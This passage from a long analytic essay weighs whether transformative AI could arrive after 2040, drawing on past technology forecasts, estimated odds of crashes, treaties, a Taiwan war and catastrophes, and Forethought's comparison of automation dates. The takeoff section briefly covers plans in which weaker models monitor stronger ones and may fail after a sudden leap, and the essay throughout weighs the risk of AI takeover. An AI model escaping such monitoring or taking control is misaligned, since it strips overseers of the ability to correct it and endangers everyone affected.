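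Preparations for such a world have to work without foreign suppliers, and often without a power grid. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks for crops that could feed New Zealand through a nuclear winter if all its trade ended. Other researchers study seaweed, simple greenhouses, and protein from microbes grown in tanks. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods for the 150-million-tonne case, but leaves open how much industry would survive to produce them. According to Existential Crunch, there is no physical reason why people could not grow enough food. Trade and coordination are the harder problem, it argues, and almost nobody has studied how to keep countries exporting food after a nuclear war.

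Food stores would help for a while, but the world holds only about nine months' worth. Governments could agree now, with little effort, on who would ship grain to whom, though they might break those agreements under pressure. For a pandemic, the most useful stockpile may be protective equipment for the people who run power stations, waterworks and chip factories. A vaccine platform would also be valuable, as long as its factory could still get supplies. After a full nuclear war, the factory probably couldn't get them, and an endowment of company shares would be worth very little. Farmers could still plant frost-resistant wheat, but only if somebody had already tested the variety and stored the seed.

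## How far technologies that arrived late are a guide to AI

Each delay discussed so far has a specific cause, such as a crash or a war, but there is also a more general argument for late arrival. People have promised fusion power, supersonic travel and thinking machines for decades, and the expected dates keep moving back. A cautious planner might therefore add ten or twenty years to any confident forecast, without identifying what would cause the delay. Whether that makes sense depends on how often such forecasts have been too early, and by how much.

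### Studies of forecasting accuracy

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), eight judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and by their average rating about 45 had come true. Computers had become widespread in business, for example, but human hibernation had not been achieved. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) concludes from the book's wording that Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 to come true. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) had similarly found that fewer than half of earlier American predictions had come true or were on the way, and that specialists in a field predicted it no better than other people.

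These studies count how many predictions came true but don't measure how far off the dates were. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) applied a stricter test to about 300 forecasts. The event had to happen within 30 percent of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would pass if the event came between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, compared with only 14 percent of longer ones.

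Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same test to 435 forecasts of ten years or more, covering population and the economy as well as technology. About 35 percent passed, compared with 21 percent of random guesses. This time, forecasts of more than 20 years did no worse than ten-year ones. Only 16 percent of forecasts made by simply asking experts passed.

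Both studies found that forecasters overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it, but timing errors could be measured only for events that had happened. The finding therefore doesn't refute the idea that forecast dates are usually too early. In Mullins's main analysis, 236 of 423 forecasts had come true. If half of those came true late, and the other 187 also count as late, then about 72 percent of the forecasts gave dates that were too early. That figure is too high for technology alone, because some of the 187 were predictions about populations or growth rates that were wrong rather than late. The problem is clearest in the experts' forecasts, where the 19 that came true did so six years early on average, but about 40 had not come true.

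Kott and Perconti report the best results. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about army technology in 2020, some of them from a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score each one from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.76. But their test was easier, because a technology counted if anyone in the world had successfully tested a full system, offered it for sale or tried it in the field, even if hardly anyone used it or it had appeared long before 2020.

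| Study | Forecasts | Test | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Judges say it happened | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Within 30% of the predicted wait | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, ten years or more ahead | Same | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | It exists somewhere by 2020 | 76% (average score) |

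In several of these studies, forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. In Albright's study, about 80 percent of forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, armor and vehicles. The record of aircraft and power stations may therefore be a poor guide to software.

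### Five late technologies

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. But hot plasma leaked out of magnetic fields much faster than early theory suggested, and a power plant also needs walls that can withstand years of bombardment by neutrons. Under a 1976 US government plan, a crash program would have had a demonstration plant running by 1990. The plan also included a level of funding so low that fusion would never arrive, and actual funding later fell below it. In 2022 a laser experiment in California got more energy out of its fuel than the lasers had delivered to it, but the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fuel released. Bhabha's two decades ended in 1975, and no fusion plant supplies electricity yet.

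Supersonic passenger flight arrived and then disappeared. Airlines took options on more than 70 Concordes in the 1960s, and US officials expected to sell hundreds of a larger American rival. Concorde entered service in 1976, but only 14 flew for airlines, and the last retired in 2003. Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and oil prices had quadrupled just before it entered service. The US also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, which ruled out most of the profitable routes.

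Nuclear electricity worked too, but spread far less than its supporters expected. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but in that year there were 104. Building costs rose severalfold as safety rules tightened and designs changed during construction, and demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 strengthened public opposition, but by then new orders had almost stopped. France, where a state-owned company built many reactors to a few standard designs, increased nuclear power's share of its electricity from less than a tenth to about three quarters in under 20 years.

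In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years. The main problem was rare situations. A car can learn normal driving from data, but eventually it will encounter a mattress on the highway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Proving that it handles such situations safely also takes a long time. American drivers kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95 percent confident that it was safer.

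Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, eight years after Brin's forecast. By early 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, a tiny share of American car trips. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. The abilities grow faster than companies can put them to use, he argues, because companies have to go "from city to city" and deal with each regulator.

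In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted human-level AI within 20 years. It is now about four decades overdue. He and Allen Newell had also predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about 40. Simon lacked both the methods and the hardware. The fastest computer of 1965 performed about three million operations a second, and at that speed, training GPT-4 would have taken about 200 billion years. AI winters then cut funding for research into better methods.

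### Matching the reasons to the causes of delay

| Technology | What held it back | Closest cause of delay for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Hard physics, materials, thin funding | Shortage of ideas or money |
| Supersonic flight | Fuel costs, noise rules | Slow adoption, some deliberate restraint |
| Nuclear electricity | Building costs, public opposition | Slow adoption and deliberate restraint |
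| Self-driving cars | Rare situations, local approval | Slow adoption |
| Simon's human-level AI | Too little compute, missing methods, funding cuts | Shortages, then AI winters |

Supersonic airliners, nuclear reactors and driverless cars all existed within a few years of when people expected them. Widespread use came late or never came, much as factories took decades to reorganize around electric power. AI in 2026 is more like these three than like fusion, since it already works and customers pay for it. The comparison therefore supports a delay in AI's economic effects more than a delay in its abilities.

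None of the five technologies was late mainly because of a war or a global catastrophe. War has sped up many technologies, so there is little precedent for one delaying a new technology by destroying the factories it depends on, as a conflict over Taiwan could. A planner has to judge that risk from the details of chip supply.

### A century of AI forecasts in one spreadsheet

Human-level AI has also failed to arrive by dates that forecasters predicted. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third expected it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions whose dates had passed showed the same pattern as the rest, so later forecasters may have been repeating the mistakes of earlier ones. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any predicted date for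 AI.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reported that experts' predictions about AI looked like everyone else's, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column. The column seems to have recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. After the predictions were regrouped, 54 percent of those by people working specifically on human-level AI put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers.

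AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives two reasons to expect such optimism. People who think AI is near are more likely to enter the field, which might make typical predictions about two decades too early. Short forecasts are also more likely to be published, which might account for up to another decade. Both numbers are guesses, but a poll from the early 1970s also suggests that the best-known forecasts were unusually optimistic. The British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked computer scientists when human-level AI would arrive, and most thought it would take until at least 2014, so Simon's famous prediction did not reflect what most of his colleagues believed.

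Recent forecasts that progress was about to stop have also done badly. In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kokotajlo, in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, says developers have overcome every such barrier within a couple of years. He thinks the most plausible remaining barrier is AI's need for huge amounts of data, though this is less of a problem for AI research, where developers can generate plenty. But his examples go back only as far as deep learning. Skeptics were right about the methods of the early 1970s and the late 1980s, though anyone who expected progress to stall again because of those cases would have been wrong for most of the years since 2012.

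### Technologies that came early

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for 50 years. In October 1903 *The New York Times* suggested that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. The Wrights flew ten weeks later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor in 1942 with wartime money.

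Mathematics is the clearest recent example. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey on when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040.

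In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Scientific American reports that it solves the problem as written, but that some experts think it relies on a loophole in the wording. Whether or not that solution counts, a second result showed that the forecasts had been too late. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an unreleased Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

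Häggström (2026) writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that a few days before the reported proof, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for when the hypothesis would be proved was 2035, and that a month before that, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Some of the Metaculus forecasts were probably out of date, because many people don't update theirs (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Even so, hardly anyone expected a proof in 2026.

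Armstrong and Sotala argued in 2012 that people can often predict how long hard work will take, but not when someone will have an insight. They used this problem as an example, saying that nobody could predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved. A proof that arrived decades earlier than expected fits their argument as well as one that arrived decades late would have.

### Why both records mislead

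Rutherford's remark and Simon's prediction are famous because they were wrong. Few people quote the many engineers who correctly doubted that families would soon commute by helicopter. Anyone who compiles well-known mistakes can make forecasters look far too optimistic or far too timid, depending on which quotations they choose.

Two recent scorecards for AI show how much the results depend on which forecasts are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, grades "the loudest public predictions". By September it had settled five, and four had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd looked mostly at surveys and forecasting panels and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters did worst. The heads of AI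 companies were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

The second scorecard has a selection problem too. People tend to write forecasting questions about tests on which AI is already improving, such as mathematics and coding, and rarely about tasks such as unblocking a drain. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than most because AI researchers had named it in advance as a warning sign. In Mowshowitz's article, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that after earlier proofs one could still ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

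The two scorecards are more consistent than they first seem. Recent forecasts have expected AI's capabilities to arrive too late, while the bold ones have expected AI to take over work too early. Three of the four failures in AI Forecast Ledger were of this second kind: replacing radiologists, writing 90 percent of code, and joining the workforce. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

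### A wider spread or a later date

A planner could respond to this record by widening the range of dates or by moving its middle later. These two changes affect the chance of late arrival quite differently.

The next table shows the chance that transformative AI comes after 2040. It assumes that waiting times follow a lognormal curve, on which a wait more than twice the median is as likely as one less than half the median. In the second column, 35 percent of outcomes fall within 30 percent of the median wait, matching the success rate that Mullins found. The third column uses the 14 percent from Fye and colleagues instead. The last column goes back to 35 percent but doubles the median wait.

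| Median date | 35% spread | 14% spread | 35% spread, wait doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3% | 24% | 21% |
| 2038 | 41% | 46% | 79% |
| 2050 | 79% | 62% | 96% |

A wider spread moves everyone's estimate of the chance of late arrival toward one half. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2030 should therefore consider late arrival much more likely, while someone who expects it in 2050 should consider early arrival more likely. Doubling the wait raises the chance of late arrival in every row, but would be justified only if forecasts like these were consistently too early.

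Technologies that arrived late have not been a good guide to AI's abilities. Simon's forecast was far too early and those of the researchers surveyed in 2024 were far too late, so the record supports a wider spread but not a later median. Late technologies are a better guide to AI's economic effects. Reactors, airliners and driverless cars all spread more slowly than their builders expected, so a forecaster who assumes that a capable model will quickly transform the economy should add some years. The first public driverless taxis took eight years instead of five, which suggests a modest correction, though nuclear power shows that the delay can last for decades.

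Forecasters who have already allowed for all this should not adjust for it again. The record of late technologies gives Ord little reason to change his median of 2038, because his 80 percent range, from 3 to 100 years, is already wider than the 35 percent spread in the table, and his definition of transformative AI depends on its effects on the world.

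## How likely each cause is, and whether it could delay AI by decades

The record of earlier technologies supports a wide range of arrival dates, but it doesn't show how likely a crash, a treaty or a war is. For each cause of delay, a planner needs to know both the chance that it happens and the chance that it pushes transformative AI past 2040 if it does. Another US recession before 2040 is close to certain, but an ordinary one might delay AI by only a few months. A nuclear war between the US and Russia is unlikely, but almost any such war would delay AI past 2040.

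### Odds for Taiwan

Forecasters have published more probability estimates for Taiwan than for any other cause, and they disagree widely. In November 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) was 20 percent by 2028, 30 percent by 2030 and 41 percent by 2035. The forecast on Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) was 40 percent by 2030 and 70 percent by 2035. Joel McGuire, an amateur forecaster who has ranked highly on the site, thinks its forecasts are a little too high. He puts the chance of an invasion within ten years at 25 percent in McGuire and Ottinger's *Formosa*.

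The consensus forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, also from late 2025, was only a 1 percent chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. At that rate, the risk over nine years would be about 17 percent, less than half of Metaculus's figure for an invasion alone. Both forecasts could be right if most of the danger comes later. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that US officials consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. Purges have set back China's military, and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election.

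Surveys of experts produce larger numbers. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) found that 70 percent of 447 respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. The 70 percent is a share of respondents, not the probability of an attack. If those respondents put the chance at 55 percent and everyone else put it at 20 percent, the average would be about 45 percent. Results also depend on who is surveyed. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (Von Sydow, 2024) cites a 2022 survey of 64 China experts in which only 8 percent thought an invasion likely within ten years, though 52 percent thought China would probably use lesser force. Von Sydow found no public study that estimated the risk with a statistical model.

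In the survey by Aylward and colleagues, 58 percent of respondents also expected AI to match human cognitive abilities by 2036. If everyone answered both questions, at least 28 percent must have expected both this and the attack. They presumably think either that AI will come first or that a war would not delay it for long.

### Odds for the other causes

Financial forecasts mostly concern bubbles and recessions, not AI winters. *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes its estimate from Owen Lamont, an economist at the investment firm Acadian. Economists in London and Cambridge had a language model score 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for signs of speculation. Their estimates of the odds of an AI bubble in September 2026 ranged up to 97 percent, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026). *Academics Say AI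 Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that their method gives 94 percent for the period before the dot-com crash, but that they also found journalists often warn of bubbles that never burst.

A bubble can last for years, so these estimates are consistent with a much lower chance of a crash soon. On October 10, before the worst of the autumn sell-off, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 6 percent chance that the bubble would burst by the end of 2026 (24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026)). At the same rate, the chance over a full year would be about 24 percent. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists most often expected the next US recession to start in 2029 or later, with a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause. None of these figures is the chance that AI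 funding collapses and stays low for years, and no good estimate of that exists.

The main published estimate for deliberate restraint comes from the AI Futures Project, which gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance, as Rodriguez and Cox report. This is a rough judgment by people who want the deal to happen. It is also a poor guide to the chance of late arrival, because under Plan A most people still lose their jobs to AI in the 2030s. A halt like the one MIRI proposes would be much more likely to make AI arrive late, but there is no good estimate of how likely such a halt is.

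Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists the most credible reasons for a break in the trend of AI progress: investors losing confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research, which would speed progress up. It finds no single compelling reason for progress to stop before 2030, but it assigns no probabilities and doesn't cover the following decade. It gives proving a substantial new theorem unaided as an example of a task where AI had shown little improvement, but a missing ability in one year's models is weak evidence of a barrier that will last until 2040.

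Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave similar reasons for doubting explosive growth, including the years it takes to build power plants and the time businesses need to adopt new tools. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a rough median of ten years between human-level AI and its wide use. It compares AI with personal computers, though the gap could be shorter because AI could manage much of its own adoption. If human-level AI arrived at the end of 2028, a ten-year gap would end just before the cutoff.

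The estimates for catastrophes are better than those for the other causes, but they still vary widely, with forecasts of nuclear war and engineered pandemics implying between about a 1 and 13 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2040.

### From the odds of a cause to its share of late futures

Bayes' rule combines the two numbers that a planner needs:

P(cause | late) = P(cause) × P(late | cause) / P(late)

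The vertical bar means "given", so P(late | cause) is the chance that AI is late if the cause occurs. The next table applies the rule to invented numbers. Each future counts only once, under the cause that delays AI most, so that the rows add up.

| Main obstacle | Chance of it | Chance AI is late, given it | Chance of both | Share of late futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 20% | 30% | 6% | 24% |
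| Shortage of inputs or ideas | 15% | 50% | 7.5% | 30% |
| Financial crash | 25% | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| Deliberate restraint | 10% | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| War over Taiwan | 10% | 30% | 3% | 12% |
| Pandemic or nuclear war | 2% | 75% | 1.5% | 6% |
| No serious obstacle | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 25% | 100% |

A crash is the most likely obstacle in this table, but it accounts for only 12 percent of futures in which AI arrives late, because most crashes would delay AI by a few years at most. War over Taiwan is less than half as likely as a crash but accounts for the same share. A catastrophe is a twelfth as likely as a crash and accounts for half that share.

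The chances in the first column are lower than the chances that these events happen at all. For example, the 10 percent for Taiwan leaves out conflicts that barely affect chip supply, such as a short quarantine. That exclusion matters because the experts surveyed by Lin, Hart and colleagues thought a quarantine was China's most likely way of coercing Taiwan in the next five years.

The figures for restraint and shortages are averages over mild and severe cases, such as a one-year slowdown and a halt lasting decades. In both rows, most of the futures where AI arrives late come from the severe cases.

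### Changing one number

The result depends heavily on some of the guesses. If a crash drove so many researchers out of the field that it had a 40 percent chance of making AI late, then with the other guesses unchanged, crashes would go from a minor explanation for late arrival to the leading one.

| Chance that a crash makes AI late | Chance of late arrival overall | Share of late futures due to a crash |
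|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 5% |
| 12% | 25% | 12% |
| 40% | 32% | 31% |

The tenfold disagreement about how likely catastrophes are matters about as much. If the chance of one by 2040 is 13 percent instead of 2 percent, and the extra 11 percentage points are taken from the probability of futures with no serious obstacle, catastrophes account for 29 percent of late futures instead of 6 percent. A funder who considers catastrophes too unlikely to plan for is relying on the lower estimates.

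The mix of causes also depends on when AI would arrive if nothing delayed it. If that date is 2029, a five-year delay would rarely make AI late, but a full nuclear war would make it late almost regardless of the original date. Halving every figure in the main table's second column except the one for catastrophe would cut the overall chance of late arrival from 25 to about 13 percent. Catastrophe's share of that chance would nearly double, to 11 percent. People with short timelines should therefore expect late worlds to be rarer, and a larger share of them to be badly damaged.

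### When one cause brings on another

Counting each future once obscures cases where several moderate delays add up. Suppose AI would otherwise arrive in 2033, and three obstacles each have a 25 percent chance of delaying it by three years. AI arrives after 2040 only if all three delays occur. If they are independent, the chance of that is 1.6 percent. But if the first delay raises the chance of the second to 50 percent, and the first two together raise the chance of the third to 50 percent, the chance of all three is 6 percent, four times as high.

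The delays add up fully only if they come one after another. If a war alone would delay AI by four years, and the crash it triggered would alone delay AI by two, the total delay is between four and six years, because researchers who already lack new chips lose less when their employer also runs short of money.

A war over Taiwan would very likely cause a crash. Technology companies make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500, a broad index of US shares, according to Econbrowser, so a collapse in AI spending would be hard to separate from a general market crash. A war could also turn nuclear. McGuire and Ottinger multiply forecasters' 37 percent chance of an invasion by a 50 percent chance that the US fights and a 5 percent chance that the fighting turns nuclear, which gives 0.9 percent, or 0.6 percent with McGuire's own estimate for an invasion. Either figure is a large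 part of the 2 percent that the main table gives for all catastrophes.

A crash could make regulation weaker or stronger. Legislators have little reason to restrain a technology that seems to have failed, and bankrupt companies might sell their chips to hundreds of buyers, which would make a later treaty harder to verify. But a poorer industry would have less to spend on lobbying, and a government that rescued an AI company could attach conditions. The US Congress passed strict new rules for banks in 2010, after taxpayers had bailed them out. Public anger after an AI crash would probably lead first to laws about lending and accounting, because it would be about lost savings.

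Some causes make others less likely. A working agreement between the US and China would give each side something to lose by going to war, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would make such an agreement much harder to reach. McGuire and Ottinger assume that an invasion would reduce the prospects for cooperation on AI and biological risks by a third, which seems too small a reduction for two countries that might be at war. A future with both a lasting treaty and a war over Taiwan should therefore be less likely than it would be if the two were independent.

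### Signs that would change the odds

Some events would make a cause more likely, while others would make it more likely to last.

| Cause | Signs that it is coming | Signs that it could last past 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Models improve but productivity barely changes | New firms built around AI fail to win customers from old ones |
| Shortage | Chip rents keep rising, or extra compute stops improving models | Automated research fails to restore progress |
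| Financial crash | Large AI companies cut their spending | Researchers leave and students don't replace them |
| Deliberate restraint | The US and China jointly test ways to track chips | Governments restrict research as well as training runs |
| War over Taiwan | China's military resolves its readiness problems | Chip packaging outside Taiwan falls behind schedule |
| Pandemic or nuclear war | Nuclear powers fight each other directly | Chipmaking regions lose food, power or skilled workers |

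One of these signs could appear soon. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) reports that 52 percent of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected a hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. In the same survey, 34 percent named an AI bubble as the main risk to the world economy, up from 23 percent a month earlier, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). Yet in early December the hyperscalers planned to raise spending by 500 billion dollars over its 2026 level. If one of them announced a cut, a crash would look more likely, but the cut would be little evidence of whether researchers would leave the field.

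The US officials in The Straits Times think the danger to Taiwan will grow if the Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth term in the 2028 election, especially if President Lai Ching-te is re-elected. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) expects China to hold back in the next few years as long as Taiwan doesn't declare independence or cross another of Beijing's red lines. On Metaculus, 19 forecasters put the chance of an invasion by 2035 at 10 percent if China promised not to use force and 41 percent if it didn't. Part of that gap exists because a government planning an invasion would be less likely to make such a promise.

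If AI progress does slow, the price of renting chips will help identify the reason. Rental prices should rise if chips are scarce, whether because of a war or because factories can't keep up with demand, and fall if investors have stopped funding developers. They might also fall if the field lacks an idea it needs to progress, because developers would see little point in larger experiments. In that case, models should stop improving before investment falls, whereas in a purely financial crash investment would fall while models were still improving.

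## Whether the world would be safer when transformative AI finally came

People who want to slow AI down usually hope to use the extra time to make it safer. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), two researchers compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. They ended up unsure whether the future would look better if AI came later, though they had expected it would because an early arrival seemed so chaotic.

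### Why more time could help

A late takeoff may also be a slow one. If each improvement in AI turns out to be hard, AI will take longer both to reach human level and to get far beyond it. AI can speed up its own progress by writing better software, designing better chips or building more chips. Forethought expects a late takeoff to depend more on chip production, which is much slower than improving software.

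The speed of AI progress matters because many plans for controlling advanced AI use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones for bad behavior, strengthen security and help with safety research. This could work if each new model is only a little more capable than its supervisor, but after a sudden leap, the supervisor might not understand what it is supposed to check.

If transformative AI arrived 8 to 18 years later than 2027, the world would also have that much longer to make progress in fields such as computer security and philosophy, perhaps with AI's help. Governments would have more time to notice the danger and pay people to work on it.

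However, the argument about takeoff speed depends on why AI was late. If it was late because the research was difficult, the remaining steps are probably difficult too. A delay caused by a crash or a treaty wouldn't be evidence of that. AI could be as close to a fast takeoff as it was before the delay, with better chips to run on.

### What could get worse in the meantime

Ord's essay for Forethought describes how much could change by 2035. If transformative AI came in 2028, he would expect the same American president and mostly the same leading companies and technologies. By 2035, the US would be in the presidential term after next. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote, so AI's core methods could change again in another nine. China would have had 13 years under US export controls to build its own chip industry. Unemployment might be above 10 percent, and voters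 might demand rules that no legislature would consider today.

Some of these changes could make AI safer, but they would weaken plans that rely on knowing the right people. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies. If other companies, the US government or China took the lead, those researchers would have less influence over how developers build AI. Ord therefore advises them to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now.

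Ord worries that years without transformative AI would discredit people who had warned about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that pausing too early could do similar damage, because people would decide the pause had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered.

A late arrival also makes it more likely that transformative AI will be a new kind of system. Today's models learn from human writing, which gives them a detailed picture of what people value and makes it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. An AI that had learned only by winning strategy games would lack that advantage. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that superintelligence will come from "brain-like" AI, not language models, and estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance expect otherwise. If it is right, much of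 the safety research done during a delay could be about the wrong kind of AI.

### Forethought's estimates

Forethought separates two ways of improving the long-term future. One is to make an AI takeover less likely. The value of this work is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The other is to improve that future, for example by preventing a dictator from seizing power with AI's help. The value of that work is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

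The two researchers, Mia and Will, estimated how good the future would be by first assuming that almost all its value depends on reaching something close to the best possible future. They then estimated the chance of avoiding four kinds of failure in about the next century. In each cell of the table, Mia's figure comes first and Will's second.

| If AI does not take over, the chance that | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
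|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people have good starting values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| People reflect and bargain well enough | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future (all four multiplied) | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

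Each probability assumes that things went well in the rows above it. The fourth row covers dangers such as people committing to their values too early or being misled by AI-generated ideologies.

Mia's reasoning for the first row shows why a later arrival is not necessarily safer. For 2027, she gives the US an 85 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and China a 10 percent chance. She puts the risk of a coup at 22 percent if the US leads, and the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50 percent if China does. Together these make a 24 percent chance of failure, mostly from cases where the US leads. By 2045 the risk of an American coup falls to 7 percent, but China's chance of a decisive advantage rises to 50 percent. The total is then about 27 percent (she rounds it down to 25), nearly all of it from cases where China leads.

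By these estimates, the future is worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI research is automated in 2035 rather than 2027, and 55 to 90 percent more if it is automated in 2035 rather than 2045. The numbers are very rough. Mia calls most of hers guesses, and both researchers say they could easily have ranked 2027 first with a slightly different model or on another day. Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93 percent to 75 percent.

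Will and Mia also disagree about why 2045 is worse than 2035. Most of the drop comes from the third row in Will's estimates and from the fourth row in Mia's. If Mia had kept the fourth row at its 2035 value of 55 percent, her 2045 estimate of the future's value would be about 0.22, slightly higher than her estimate for 2027.

These values leave out the risk of takeover. Forethought thinks this risk is probably lower if AI research is automated later, but does not quantify it. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 50 percent with automation in 2035, it would have to be 79 percent in 2045 on Will's published totals, or 96 percent on Mia's, for the two dates to be equally good overall. If the chance is already 70 percent in 2035, even complete safety in 2045 would not make the later date as good.

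A delay from 2027 to 2045 looks better. On Will's numbers, it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of takeover even slightly. On Mia's, it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of avoiding takeover by half, for example from 50 to 75 percent. So someone who thinks an early AI would probably take over should still prefer a late arrival, while someone who thinks the danger is small might prefer 2035.

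### Where effort would do the most good

Leverage is how much good an effort does if a particular scenario comes true. It can be high in a dangerous world because there is more danger to remove. Forethought finds that work against AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research is automated within 2 to 10 years. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on the early part of that range, and funders on the later part.

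The better scenario to focus on depends on how quickly people and money can become useful. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do more good by focusing on 2027 only if they could cut the risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in that scenario. An expert in a neglected field might manage that, but a funder with billions of dollars might not, because new organizations need time to hire and train people. A slower takeoff might also let funders pay for many AIs to do research while people could still control them.

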